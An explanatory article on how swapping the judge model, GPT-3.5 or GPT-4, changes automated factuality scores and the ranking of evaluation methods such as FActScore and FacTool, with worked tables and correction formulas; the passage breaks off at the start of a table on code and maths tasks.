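# How the choice of judge model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, changes factuality scores and the ranking of evaluation methods

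## What a judge model does in a factuality evaluation

A factuality evaluation measures how much of what a language model writes is true, or at least agrees with a trusted source. People can do the checking, but this is costly. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) spent about $4 per machine-written biography on freelance fact-checkers. Many researchers therefore use a second language model, the judge model, to decide whether each statement is correct. The model being checked is called the system under test. The evaluation method is everything around the judge: splitting the text into claims, finding evidence, wording the prompt and combining the verdicts.

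In 2023 and 2024, the judge was often one of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 or the far more expensive GPT-4. Papers from those years sometimes compared one method running on GPT-3.5 with another running on GPT-4, so a gap between the two scores could come from the method, the judge, or both.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose a chatbot, asked about Jupiter, replies: "Jupiter is a gas giant and the largest planet in the solar system. It has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and is less dense than Saturn." The reply is invented, but its last two statements are test cases from *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023), which presents a fact-checking method called FacTool.

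FacTool first uses a language model to split the reply into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The prompt limits each claim to 15 words and requires the model to replace unclear pronouns, so the end of the reply becomes "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn", which a checker can look up without the rest of the text. The Jupiter reply yields four claims. For each claim, a language model writes two search queries, and FacTool runs them on Google Search and collects the snippets that come back. The judge model then reads the claim along with its snippets, writes out its reasoning, and labels the claim true or false.

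Three of the four claims are true, so a judge that makes no mistakes gives the reply 75%. This share of supported claims is the text's factual precision. Min and colleagues define it for an answer *y* with a list of claims *A* and a knowledge source *C*, in their case Wikipedia:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A system's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines. Every claim has the same weight, however trivial, and a system gets no credit for giving more information. A system that writes a few safe sentences can therefore outscore one that writes a full and mostly correct page. Other methods combine the verdicts differently. Chern and colleagues also label whole responses, and a single false claim makes a response non-factual,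 so the Jupiter reply would be labelled non-factual.

The judge can get either of the borrowed claims wrong. FacTool running on GPT-4 misjudged how the densities of Jupiter and Saturn compare, although the snippets contained enough information to settle it. The snippets disagreed on the density figure (1.326 versus 1.33), and Chern and colleagues list such conflicts among the causes of wrong verdicts. If the judge accepts the Saturn claim and gets the rest right, the reply's score rises from 75% to 100%, although the reply is the same.

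### Which steps the language model performs

A phrase like "we used GPT-4" can refer to one of these steps or all of them. In what Chern and colleagues call FacTool "powered by GPT-4", GPT-4 writes the queries and gives the verdicts. GPT-3.5 still does the splitting, because in their tests it was about as good at that job and cheaper. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in FacTool therefore changes both the queries and the verdicts, so a better result may reflect better searches as well as better judgement of what they return.

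Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, used a model to check news summaries in two ways. In the first, one model picks a short answer out of the summary, writes a question to fit it, and then answers that question from the original article. The more words the two answers share, the higher the summary's faithfulness score, so the model never gives a verdict itself. In the second, the model rates each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. "GPT-4 as judge" describes both procedures, though they have little in common beyond the model.

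Even evaluations by people can involve language models. For FActScore, InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, split the biographies into draft claims. Human annotators revised the claims, and the verdicts on them also came from people.

### Measuring the judge against human labels

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. Chern and colleagues labelled 233 claims from 50 ChatGPT answers by hand and found 177 true and 56 false. From the percentages they report for FacTool on GPT-4, one can work back to the counts:

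| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans labelled true | 151 | 26 | 177 |
| Humans labelled false | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Total | 162 | 71 | 233 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label, 151 + 45 = 196 of 233 (84.1%). Precision on true claims is the share of accepted claims that are true, 151 of 162 (93.2%). Recall on true claims is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, 151 of 177 (85.3%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which falls sharply if either is low. Here it is 89.1%.

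The same calculation gives much worse results for the false claims. Of the 71 claims the judge rejects, 45 are false, so precision is 63.4%. Those 45 are 80.4% of all the false claims, which is the recall. The false-claim F1 is 70.9%.

When most claims are true, as they are here, useful and useless judges get similar true-claim F1 scores, so false-claim F1 better measures whether a judge catches errors. A judge that accepted every claim without reading it would score 76.0% on accuracy and 86.3% on true-claim F1, less than three points behind FacTool on GPT-4, but its false-claim F1 would be zero.

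The precision in this table describes the judge's verdicts. It is different from factual precision, which is the share of claims in the evaluated text that are true. For these 233 claims, factual precision is 76.0% by the human labels and 69.5% by the judge's verdicts.

### Two rankings

Factuality papers publish two sorts of league table, and they are easy to confuse because both can carry the judge's name and a percentage.

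Factuality evaluations produce two kinds of ranking. The first ranks systems under test by factual precision, and a high rank means that a chatbot makes few unsupported claims. Min and colleagues had human annotators check biographies of 183 people and scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI at 71.5%. The second ranks evaluation methods by how well their verdicts agree with human labels, and a high rank means that a method can be trusted, whatever it is checking. Chern and colleagues measured this agreement with accuracy and F1 when they compared FacTool with prompts that ask a model to check a claim from memory. Fu and colleagues used correlation with human annotations of errors in summaries.

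Changing the judge can alter a ranking of systems or a ranking of evaluation methods. A judge that overscores every system by ten points leaves the order of systems unchanged, but one whose errors differ between systems can change it. ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points in the human scores, so a judge that scored ChatGPT accurately but overscored InstructGPT by 20 points would swap them. Such uneven errors are plausible because systems make different kinds of mistakes. Of the 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined, ten each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence, which a weak judge might well notice. Another seven could be identified only by reading a whole page and finding the information missing. The order of evaluation methods can change if one method gains more from a stronger judge than another does.

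### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers on 1 March 2023 (The Decoder, 2023). Many papers call this judge "ChatGPT" because the same model ran the ChatGPT product. GPT-4 followed on 14 March. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $0.002 per thousand tokens, which are words or fragments of words (OpenAI, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*). At launch, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, 15 and 30 times as much (OpenAI, *GPT-4*).

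That multiplier makes claim-by-claim evaluation with GPT-4 expensive. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore data contain about 35 claims each. At launch prices, judging 500 such biographies from one system would cost roughly $40 with GPT-3.5 and $625 with GPT-4, assuming 1,000 tokens of prompt and evidence and 100 tokens of verdict per claim. GPT-4's default limit of 40,000 tokens a minute would also make the job take about eight hours. The price gap widened slightly in June 2023, when OpenAI cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's input price by a quarter. It narrowed in November with the release of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI priced at a third of GPT-4's rate for input and half for output.

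The names "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-4" each cover several versions of a model. OpenAI sold dated versions, or snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, and let the plain name "gpt-4" point to whichever version was current. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI announced that the plain names would move to new versions on 27 June 2023, and acknowledged that a new version could do worse on some tasks even when most measures improved. Chern and colleagues used the March snapshots of both models and Fu and colleagues used the June ones, so two papers that both report results "on GPT-4" may have used different judges.

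As of 26 November 2026, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 can be called through OpenAI's standard interface. OpenAI shut down the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 13 September 2024 and gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026. Its *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 endpoints. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirmed the GPT-4 shutdown four days after that date, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a tracker of product lifetimes, lists both models as ended on that day. Some developers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Two successors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are due to close on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI. To repeat a 2023 evaluation exactly, researchers would need access to the retired models as well as good records.

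In 2026, some researchers prompt a strong general model to act as the judge. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Others train a model specially for judging, such as Prometheus 2, or pool the verdicts of several different models. Some judges score whole answers instead of individual claims. Huang and colleagues show the judge four complete answers to one question, without any search results, and have it score each answer from 0 to 100 for factual reliability.

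### What a mixed comparison leaves open

Authors mixed judges for practical reasons. GPT-4 was expensive, and Fu and colleagues mention that it was also much slower. Developers had to join a waitlist for access until July 2023, so a team writing that spring might have had only GPT-3.5. A later team with a GPT-4 budget could save money by copying the earlier team's published score into its own table instead of rerunning the older method.

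Suppose method A, run on GPT-3.5, scores 80 for agreement with human labels, and method B, run on GPT-4, scores 85. These scores don't show which method is better, because A was not run on GPT-4 and B was not run on GPT-3.5. If A would score 90 on GPT-4 and B would score 75 on GPT-3.5, A is better with either judge, even though its published score is lower. If the missing scores are 85 for A and 80 for B, the methods are equally good and the judge accounts for the whole gap. If they are 80 for A and 85 for B, the judge makes no difference and B is better. If they are 83 for A and 78 for B, A is better on GPT-3.5 and B is better on GPT-4, so the ranking depends on the judge. Chern and colleagues found this last pattern in their results for FacTool.

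OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal factuality tests. But those tests graded what the models wrote themselves, and checking someone else's claim against a page of snippets is a different skill. Even if GPT-4 is the better checker on average, we can't infer from that how many points it would have added to method A's score.

A matched-judge comparison runs every method on the same judge, so a stronger model cannot account for one method's higher score. Huang and colleagues used this design to compare a single pass through a prompt with their own method, which uses the same prompt but shows the judge the four answers in seven different orders and combines the results. On 300 questions, GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 86.00% of the time with the single pass and 91.33% with the seven orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.33% and 89.67%. The extra calls do not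 seem to explain the gains either, because asking the judge repeatedly about the answers in their original order brought no stable improvement. The size of the gain still depended on the judge, at 5.33 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.33 for Claude. The evidence for a gain is also weaker with Claude, where 17 questions improved and 7 got worse.

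## FActScore: a judge that is better on single claims can give a worse total

To automate the work of their human fact-checkers, Min and colleagues tried two judge models on the same human-labelled claims. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Inst-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open LLaMA model with extra training in following instructions. GPT-4 was only a system under test in this study. ChatGPT was both a judge and a system under test, so "GPT-3.5" below means the judge and "ChatGPT" means the writer of biographies.

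### Two judges on the same claims

For each claim, the estimator retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives the judge a prompt with the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". Min and colleagues also tried adding a check called nonparametric probability, which uses a different model. The check hides the words of the claim one at a time, and the model estimates how likely each hidden word is by looking up similar text. If the average likelihood is too low, the check rejects the claim. In the combined version, a claim counts as supported only if the judge and the check both accept it.

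The check can catch mistakes that come from a judge's priors. Inst-LLaMA accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. The check rejected the claim because a passage describes him as Canadian.

The table gives each estimator's total for the three systems, followed by its false-claim F1 on the same biographies.

| Estimator | InstructGPT total | ChatGPT total | PerplexityAI total | InstructGPT F1 | ChatGPT F1 | PerplexityAI F1 |
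|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | | | |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval and check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval and check | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

With retrieval alone, GPT-3.5 looks like a better judge than Inst-LLaMA. It has the higher F1 on all three systems and ranks them in the same order as the human labels. Inst-LLaMA scores ChatGPT 3.8 points above PerplexityAI, although ChatGPT is 13.2 points lower according to the human labels.

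With the check added, Inst-LLaMA still has a lower F1 than GPT-3.5 with retrieval on every system, but its totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT are now closer to the human ones. They are off by 1.4 and 0.4 points, while those from GPT-3.5 are off by 5.1 and 6.8. GPT-3.5 gives the better total only for PerplexityAI, where it is off by 0.8 points and Inst-LLaMA by 9.9.

How much the judge changes the score also depends on the evaluation method. When Min and colleagues had both judges work without the Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 scored the three systems 32 to 40 points higher than Inst-LLaMA did. With the passages, the two judges' scores differed by at most 10.3 points. Adding the check raised Inst-LLaMA's F1 on every system but lowered GPT-3.5's.

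### How wrong verdicts cancel

A total depends only on how many claims the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts one claim and wrongly rejects another, the two errors cancel out in the total, although F1 counts both. Min and colleagues found that most of GPT-3.5's errors were unsupported claims it accepted, which raised its totals. The errors of Inst-LLaMA with the check were split more evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

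The published figures allow a rough reconstruction for ChatGPT's biographies, because the F1 and the shares of claims that the humans and the judge reject together fix the number of correct rejections. Per 1,000 claims, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepts about 107 and wrongly rejects about 44. That is 151 mistakes, and they leave about 63 too many claims accepted. Inst-LLaMA with the check wrongly accepts about 121 and wrongly rejects about 122. It makes some 243 mistakes, and almost all of them cancel. (These counts are approximate, since the totals average over biographies while the F1 pools all claims.)

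The most extreme case in the table is Inst-LLaMA with retrieval alone on PerplexityAI. Its total is within 0.1 points of the human total, but its F1 of 51.1 is the lowest of all.

A stronger judge might not remove most of GPT-3.5's errors. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of its wrong verdicts, 70% involved claims for which the retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way. Another 17% were caused by irrelevant passages, and in 3% the judge was wrong even with the right passage. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge that made better use of the same passages could fix perhaps a fifth of the errors.

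### The expected score

The cancelling is easier to see in a formula. Let θ be the true factual precision, *t* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The judge then accepts θ*t* of all claims correctly and (1 − θ)*f* wrongly, so the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \theta t + (1-\theta) f = f + (t-f)\,\theta .$$

For a system with θ = 0.60, a lenient judge with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30 gives a score of 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69. A stricter judge with *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10 gives 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. In this example, the stricter judge is also more accurate, with 90% of its verdicts right compared with 85% for the lenient judge.

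A judge with *t* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.30 gets only 76% of its verdicts right, but its score is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, exactly the true value. Someone who chose among the three judges by comparing their totals with the true value on this one system would pick the least accurate.

Its success would not carry over to other systems. Subtracting θ from the score gives the error in the total:

$$\text{score} - \theta = (1-\theta) f - \theta(1-t).$$

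This error is zero only at θ = *f*/(*f* + 1 − *t*). A judge overrates systems below that point and underrates systems above it. For the poor judge the point is 0.60, so it would underrate a system with a true precision of 0.80, giving it 0.70.

Something similar seems to have happened to Inst-LLaMA with the check, whose score was almost exactly right for ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. On ChatGPT's biographies, its rates were roughly *t* = 0.79 and *f* = 0.29. With those rates, the formula predicts a score of about 65 for PerplexityAI, whose human score is 71.5. So about two thirds of the shortfall would have appeared even if the judge had had the same rates on both systems. But the same rates predict about 51 for InstructGPT, and the judge gave it 41.1, so the rates evidently differed between systems.

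### When the order can flip

Suppose a judge has the same *t* and *f* for two systems, A and B. The constant *f* drops out of the difference between their scores:

$$\text{score}_B - \text{score}_A = (t-f)(\theta_B - \theta_A).$$

The measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*. A true gap of 10 points becomes 6.5 points with the lenient judge above and 8 with the stricter one. The order stays the same as long as *t* is greater than *f*, meaning the judge accepts supported claims more often than unsupported ones. Apart from sampling noise, such a judge can reverse the order of two systems only if its error rates differ between them.

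With retrieval alone, Inst-LLaMA's totals cannot come from the same pair of rates for every system. Inst-LLaMA widened ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from 15.8 points to 18.8, but equal rates can never widen a gap, because they multiply it by *t* − *f*, which is at most 1. By the same rough reconstruction as before, Inst-LLaMA accepted about 30% of the unsupported claims in InstructGPT's biographies and about 50% of those in ChatGPT's, which raised ChatGPT's score more. It also rejected about 20% of PerplexityAI's supported claims, compared with 7% to 10% for the other two systems, and this lowered PerplexityAI's score.

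Overall, Inst-LLaMA overrated ChatGPT by 17.1 points and PerplexityAI by 0.1. The difference of 17.0 was enough to overturn a gap of 13.2.

GPT-3.5's largest overestimate, 6.8 points, was for ChatGPT's biographies. The false claims in them may be hard to reject, since Inst-LLaMA overestimated the same biographies by much more. The overestimate is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 has a bias towards its own output.

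Some of the mismatch comes from claims that annotators marked as irrelevant. The published percentages show that such claims lower the human score just as unsupported ones do. One biography wrongly said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The annotators marked the further claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show as irrelevant, since it mattered only if she had appeared in it. A judge given only that claim and the question "True or False?" could reasonably accept it. Systems that produce more such claims will tend to have a higher *f*.

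### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves out

Min and colleagues then applied their two preferred estimators, GPT-3.5 with retrieval and Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and the check, to biographies of 500 other people. The biographies came from 12 language models, including GPT-4, and from human writers. Across these 13 sources, the two estimators' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

This is good evidence that either estimator can separate strong systems from weak ones. We can learn little from it about the level of the scores, because a Pearson correlation stays the same if one judge shifts every score by the same amount or shrinks every gap by the same factor. The correlation also only compares two automatic estimators with each other, because the 500 new biographies per system had no human labels.

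*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reprints the scores for ten of the systems. GPT-4 gets 73.1 from the GPT-3.5 estimator and 59.9 from the Inst-LLaMA one, while the weakest system, StableLM 7B, gets 17.3 and 16.3. GPT-4 and ChatGPT swap the top two places, with GPT-4 ahead by 1.5 points under GPT-3.5 and behind by 0.5 under Inst-LLaMA. Because the scores are spread over more than 50 points, a swap that small barely affects the correlation. Min and colleagues reasonably called the two systems comparable and advised users to run both estimators on any new system.

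### Correcting the score

If *t* and *f* are known, one can solve the formula for the true precision:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{score} - f}{t - f}.$$

The lenient judge's 0.69 becomes (0.69 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.60, and the stricter judge's 0.58 becomes (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it with *t* and *f* estimated from a calibration set, a sample of items that people have labelled.

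The correction needs *t* to be greater than *f*, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as the judge doing better than random guessing. In practice *t* should be well above *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the difference is small, because the correction divides by *t* − *f*. An error of one point in the score becomes 1.5 points in the corrected value when *t* − *f* is 0.65, and five points when it is 0.20. The correction also takes the human labels as the truth, although Min and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on only 88% of the PerplexityAI claims that two people checked.

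When comparing systems, the assumption most likely to fail is that the judge's rates are the same for each one, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. If someone had estimated Inst-LLaMA's rates on InstructGPT's biographies, at about *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30, and used them to correct the other two totals, the order would still be wrong. ChatGPT's 75.4 would become about 76, no closer to the human 58.3, and PerplexityAI's 71.6 would become about 69. No shared correction could fix the order, because when *t* exceeds *f*, the corrected value always rises with the original score. Restoring the right order requires separate rates, and therefore human labels, for each system.

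### Reruns with newer judges

Lage and Ostermann tested four newer open models as judges on the original human-labelled claims. All four kept the human ranking but made the differences in scores smaller.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
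| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |

Qwen's total was within 0.3 points of the human total for InstructGPT but 18.9 points off for PerplexityAI, so a check on InstructGPT alone would have made Qwen look excellent. Every judge also reduced the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI by a larger proportion than the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT. As with Inst-LLaMA, the error rates seem less favourable to PerplexityAI.

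The scores changed much more when Lage and Ostermann reran the whole procedure on the ten systems, with Olmo splitting the text and Gemma judging. ChatGPT fell from 71.6 under the GPT-3.5 estimator to 46.5, and GPT-4 fell from 73.1 to 50.1, though the correlation with the old scores stayed above 0.99. The judge is probably not the main cause, because Gemma scored ChatGPT only 5.1 points lower than GPT-3.5 had on the human-labelled claims. The new run also used a different model to split the text, which can change the share of claims that are true.

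*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) compared judges and prompts on the same claims and retrieved passages. It ran the FActScore prompt with three open judges, IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on 157 of the labelled ChatGPT biographies. All three judges gave a total of 0.59, close to the human total of 0.62, but their scores for individual biographies differed from the human scores by 0.16 or 0.17 on average. Changing the prompt affected the total more than changing the judge. With Llama 3.1 as the judge, the total fell from 0.59 to 0.47 and 0.38 with the prompts of two later methods, FactVerify and VeriScore respectively. Both prompts allow the judge to leave a claim undecided, and undecided claims do not count as supported.

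*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with Mistral 7B as judge, combined with the nonparametric check. On 44 of ChatGPT's biographies, the mean estimated score was 0.640 and the mean human score was 0.626, but the error for a single biography had a standard deviation of about 0.13. These estimators are therefore far more reliable for an average over many texts than for any one text.

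Soon after the original study, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used FActScore to measure whether training had made a model's biographies more accurate, and checked the result with human judges and GPT-4. The human judges scored two versions of the model at 0.582 and 0.846, while FActScore gave them 0.669 and 0.921. FActScore overestimated both by similar amounts, so its estimate of the improvement was about right. GPT-4's error counts correlated highly with FActScore's, which supports the comparison between models but not the absolute values of the scores.

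In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more directly, although in languages other than English. They had Google's Gemini Pro and GPT-4 write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, then had several judge models check the claims using Wikipedia passages in the same language. Native speakers labelled the claims twice, once using a single Wikipedia page and once using the whole internet. The results below come from only 32 biographies per language.

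| Who decides | Spanish, Gemini | Spanish, GPT-4 | Arabic, Gemini | Arabic, GPT-4 | Bengali, Gemini | Bengali, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.7 | 90.9 | 69.2 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 91.7 |
| People, one Wikipedia page | 75.4 | 88.4 | 61.6 | 81.5 | 57.5 | 60.2 |
| People, whole internet | 82.7 | 97.3 | 70.4 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 97.5 |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge moved the totals by less than five points in Spanish and Arabic, sometimes down, but raised them by 14.9 and 20.6 points in Bengali. GPT-4's Bengali totals are much too high when measured against what the Wikipedia page supports, and GPT-3.5's are closer. GPT-4's are closer when the reference is the whole internet.

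Vu and colleagues traced much of this to GPT-4's use of its own knowledge. In 100 of the 180 disagreements they examined between GPT-4 and the annotators, GPT-4 had accepted a claim that the page did not support but other sources confirmed. Under FActScore's definition, each of these counts as a wrong acceptance and raises *f*. A model with more stored knowledge can therefore do worse at this task, especially when the source contains little information, as is often the case with Bengali Wikipedia.

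## FacTool: the better method depends on the judge

Vu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often relied on its own knowledge when a Wikipedia page had too little information. Chern and colleagues had already compared judging from memory with judging from evidence. They tested Self-Check, which gives the judge only the claim, and FacTool, which also provides search results, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. They published results for all four combinations on the same claims, so we can calculate the effects of the method and the judge separately. On general-knowledge questions, Self-Check had the higher F1 with GPT-3.5, but FacTool did with GPT-4.

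### With search and without

Self-Check asks the model to look for an error in the claim, explain it, try to correct it, and then give a verdict. The zero-shot version contains only these instructions, and the three-shot version adds three worked examples. Below, "Self-Check" means the zero-shot version unless stated otherwise.

The judges were the March 2023 snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, and every method judged the same 233 claims. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 changes only the verdicts in Self-Check, whereas in FacTool it also changes the search queries. Chern and colleagues did not report a run with GPT-3.5's queries and GPT-4's verdicts, which would separate the effects of the two changes.

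The name Self-Check fits only the GPT-3.5 runs, because ChatGPT wrote all the answers and GPT-4 was checking another model's work. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the same two snapshots on a different set of ChatGPT answers and suggests that models have more trouble detecting their own errors. If that is right, some of GPT-4's advantage comes from not having written the answers.

### Four scores

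The table gives the claim-level F1 on true claims, with the differences along the edges.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Check | 84.88 | 84.99 | +0.11 |
| FacTool | 81.25 | 89.09 | +7.84 |
| Method effect | −3.63 | +4.10 | |

Replacing Self-Check with FacTool lowers the score by 3.63 points when GPT-3.5 is the judge but raises it by 4.10 points when GPT-4 is the judge. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge barely changes Self-Check's score but raises FacTool's by 7.84 points.

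The interaction is the amount by which the method effect differs between the judges. Writing *S* for the score, *F* for FacTool and *C* for Self-Check, we get

$$[S(F,\text{GPT-4})-S(C,\text{GPT-4})]-[S(F,\text{GPT-3.5})-S(C,\text{GPT-3.5})] = 4.10-(-3.63)=7.73.$$

Switching the judge from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raises FacTool's score by 7.84 points and Self-Check's by 0.11, a difference of 7.73 points. FacTool's advantage over Self-Check grows by the same amount, because both calculations combine the same four scores with the same signs.

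An interaction between judge and method doesn't always change the ranking. If FacTool had led by 2 points on GPT-3.5 and by 9.73 on GPT-4, the interaction would still be 7.73, but FacTool would be better with both judges. In the actual results, the ranking changes because the method effect is negative with one judge and positive with the other.

### Splitting a mixed comparison

If a paper reported only FacTool with GPT-4 (89.09) and Self-Check with GPT-3.5 (84.88), FacTool would lead by 4.21 points. Readers couldn't tell how much of that lead came from the method and how much from the judge.

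FacTool on GPT-4 scores 4.21 points higher than Self-Check on GPT-3.5, but how much of that lead comes from the judge depends on whether we change the judge or the method first. If we switch from Self-Check to FacTool first, the score falls by 3.63 points, and switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 then raises it by 7.84, so the judge accounts for more than the whole lead. If we switch the judge first, the score rises by 0.11 points, and switching the method then raises it by 4.10, so the method accounts for nearly all of the lead.

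Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 4.21. The share of the lead they attribute to the method differs by 7.73 points, which is the interaction between method and judge. Without an interaction, the lead would split the same way in either order.

Averaging the two orders attributes about 0.2 points to the method and 4.0 to the judge. This treats the two changes evenly, but the 0.2 is hard to use when choosing a method, because the method has to run on a particular judge and FacTool was not 0.2 points better on either of them.

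Swapping the judges reverses the ranking, with Self-Check on GPT-4 beating FacTool on GPT-3.5 by 3.74 points. Two papers could therefore use the same claims, methods and judges but recommend different methods, depending on which method each paired with GPT-4.

### Why evidence hurt GPT-3.5

Search results made GPT-3.5 a worse judge, which seems odd. When Chern and colleagues looked at individual cases, they found that it often had enough evidence but reasoned badly about it. One claim, which the human labels count as true, was that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States. The search returned a snippet crediting Makoto Hagiwara with creating the cookies in San Francisco in 1914. GPT-3.5 cited Hagiwara and San Francisco as evidence that the modern cookie was not invented in the United States, and labelled the claim false.

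In another case, GPT-3.5 rejected the claim that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice. Its response confirmed that she is one, but faulted the claim for not mentioning that she was also the first Latina on the court. The extra information in the snippets seems to have led the judge to reject a true claim.

Both mistakes are wrong rejections. The counts behind the F1 scores, which can be calculated from the published percentages, show that such rejections were the main problem.

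| | True claims accepted (of 177) | False claims rejected (of 56) | Correct verdicts (of 233) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Check, GPT-3.5 | 160 | 16 | 176 |
| FacTool, GPT-3.5 | 130 | 43 | 173 |
| Self-Check, GPT-4 | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| FacTool, GPT-4 | 151 | 45 | 196 |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, FacTool rejected 47 true claims, compared with 17 for Self-Check. Yet FacTool's prompt instructed the judge to be careful about calling anything non-factual and to support such a verdict with several pieces of evidence. With GPT-4, FacTool rejected 26 true claims, while the number of false claims it accepted fell only from 13 to 11. Most of FacTool's improvement with GPT-4 therefore came from rejecting fewer true claims.

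The counts also show that the judge effect of 0.11 within Self-Check is misleading. GPT-4 rejected 14 more of the false claims than GPT-3.5 did and accepted 10 fewer of the true ones, so it was a noticeably more sceptical judge. The F1 barely changed because these two differences almost cancelled out.

Chern and colleagues did not count how many of FacTool's errors came from bad reasoning, and GPT-3.5 may also have written worse queries. But in the fortune-cookie case, the queries were sensible and the snippets contained the answer, so the model made its mistake when it judged the claim.

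Small models still make this kind of mistake. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to check the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that contradicts the claim, marked it as contradicting, and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict.

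A much stronger judge can also do worse with evidence than without it, if the evidence is bad. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems? (2026)* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 real-world claims, using the same prompt with different evidence. Its accuracy was 81.0% with the claim alone, 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search, and 87.3% with evidence collected by human annotators. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a test set that includes a label for insufficient evidence, so part of the drop may come from reasonable use of that label when the passages didn't settle the claim.

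The result can be quite different with better search. *Retrieved but Not Read (2026)* found that search raised claim-checking accuracy by 27 to 42 points in every configuration it tested. Whether a judge benefits from evidence therefore depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the strength of the judge.

### When a program does the checking

Chern and colleagues also tested FacTool on code, mathematics and literature reviews, where it uses other tools and the language model does different work. The last column below shows how many more verdicts were correct with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

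| Task | Work left to the language model | FacTool F1, GPT-3.5 | FacTool F1, GPT-4 | Judge effect | Additional correct verdicts |
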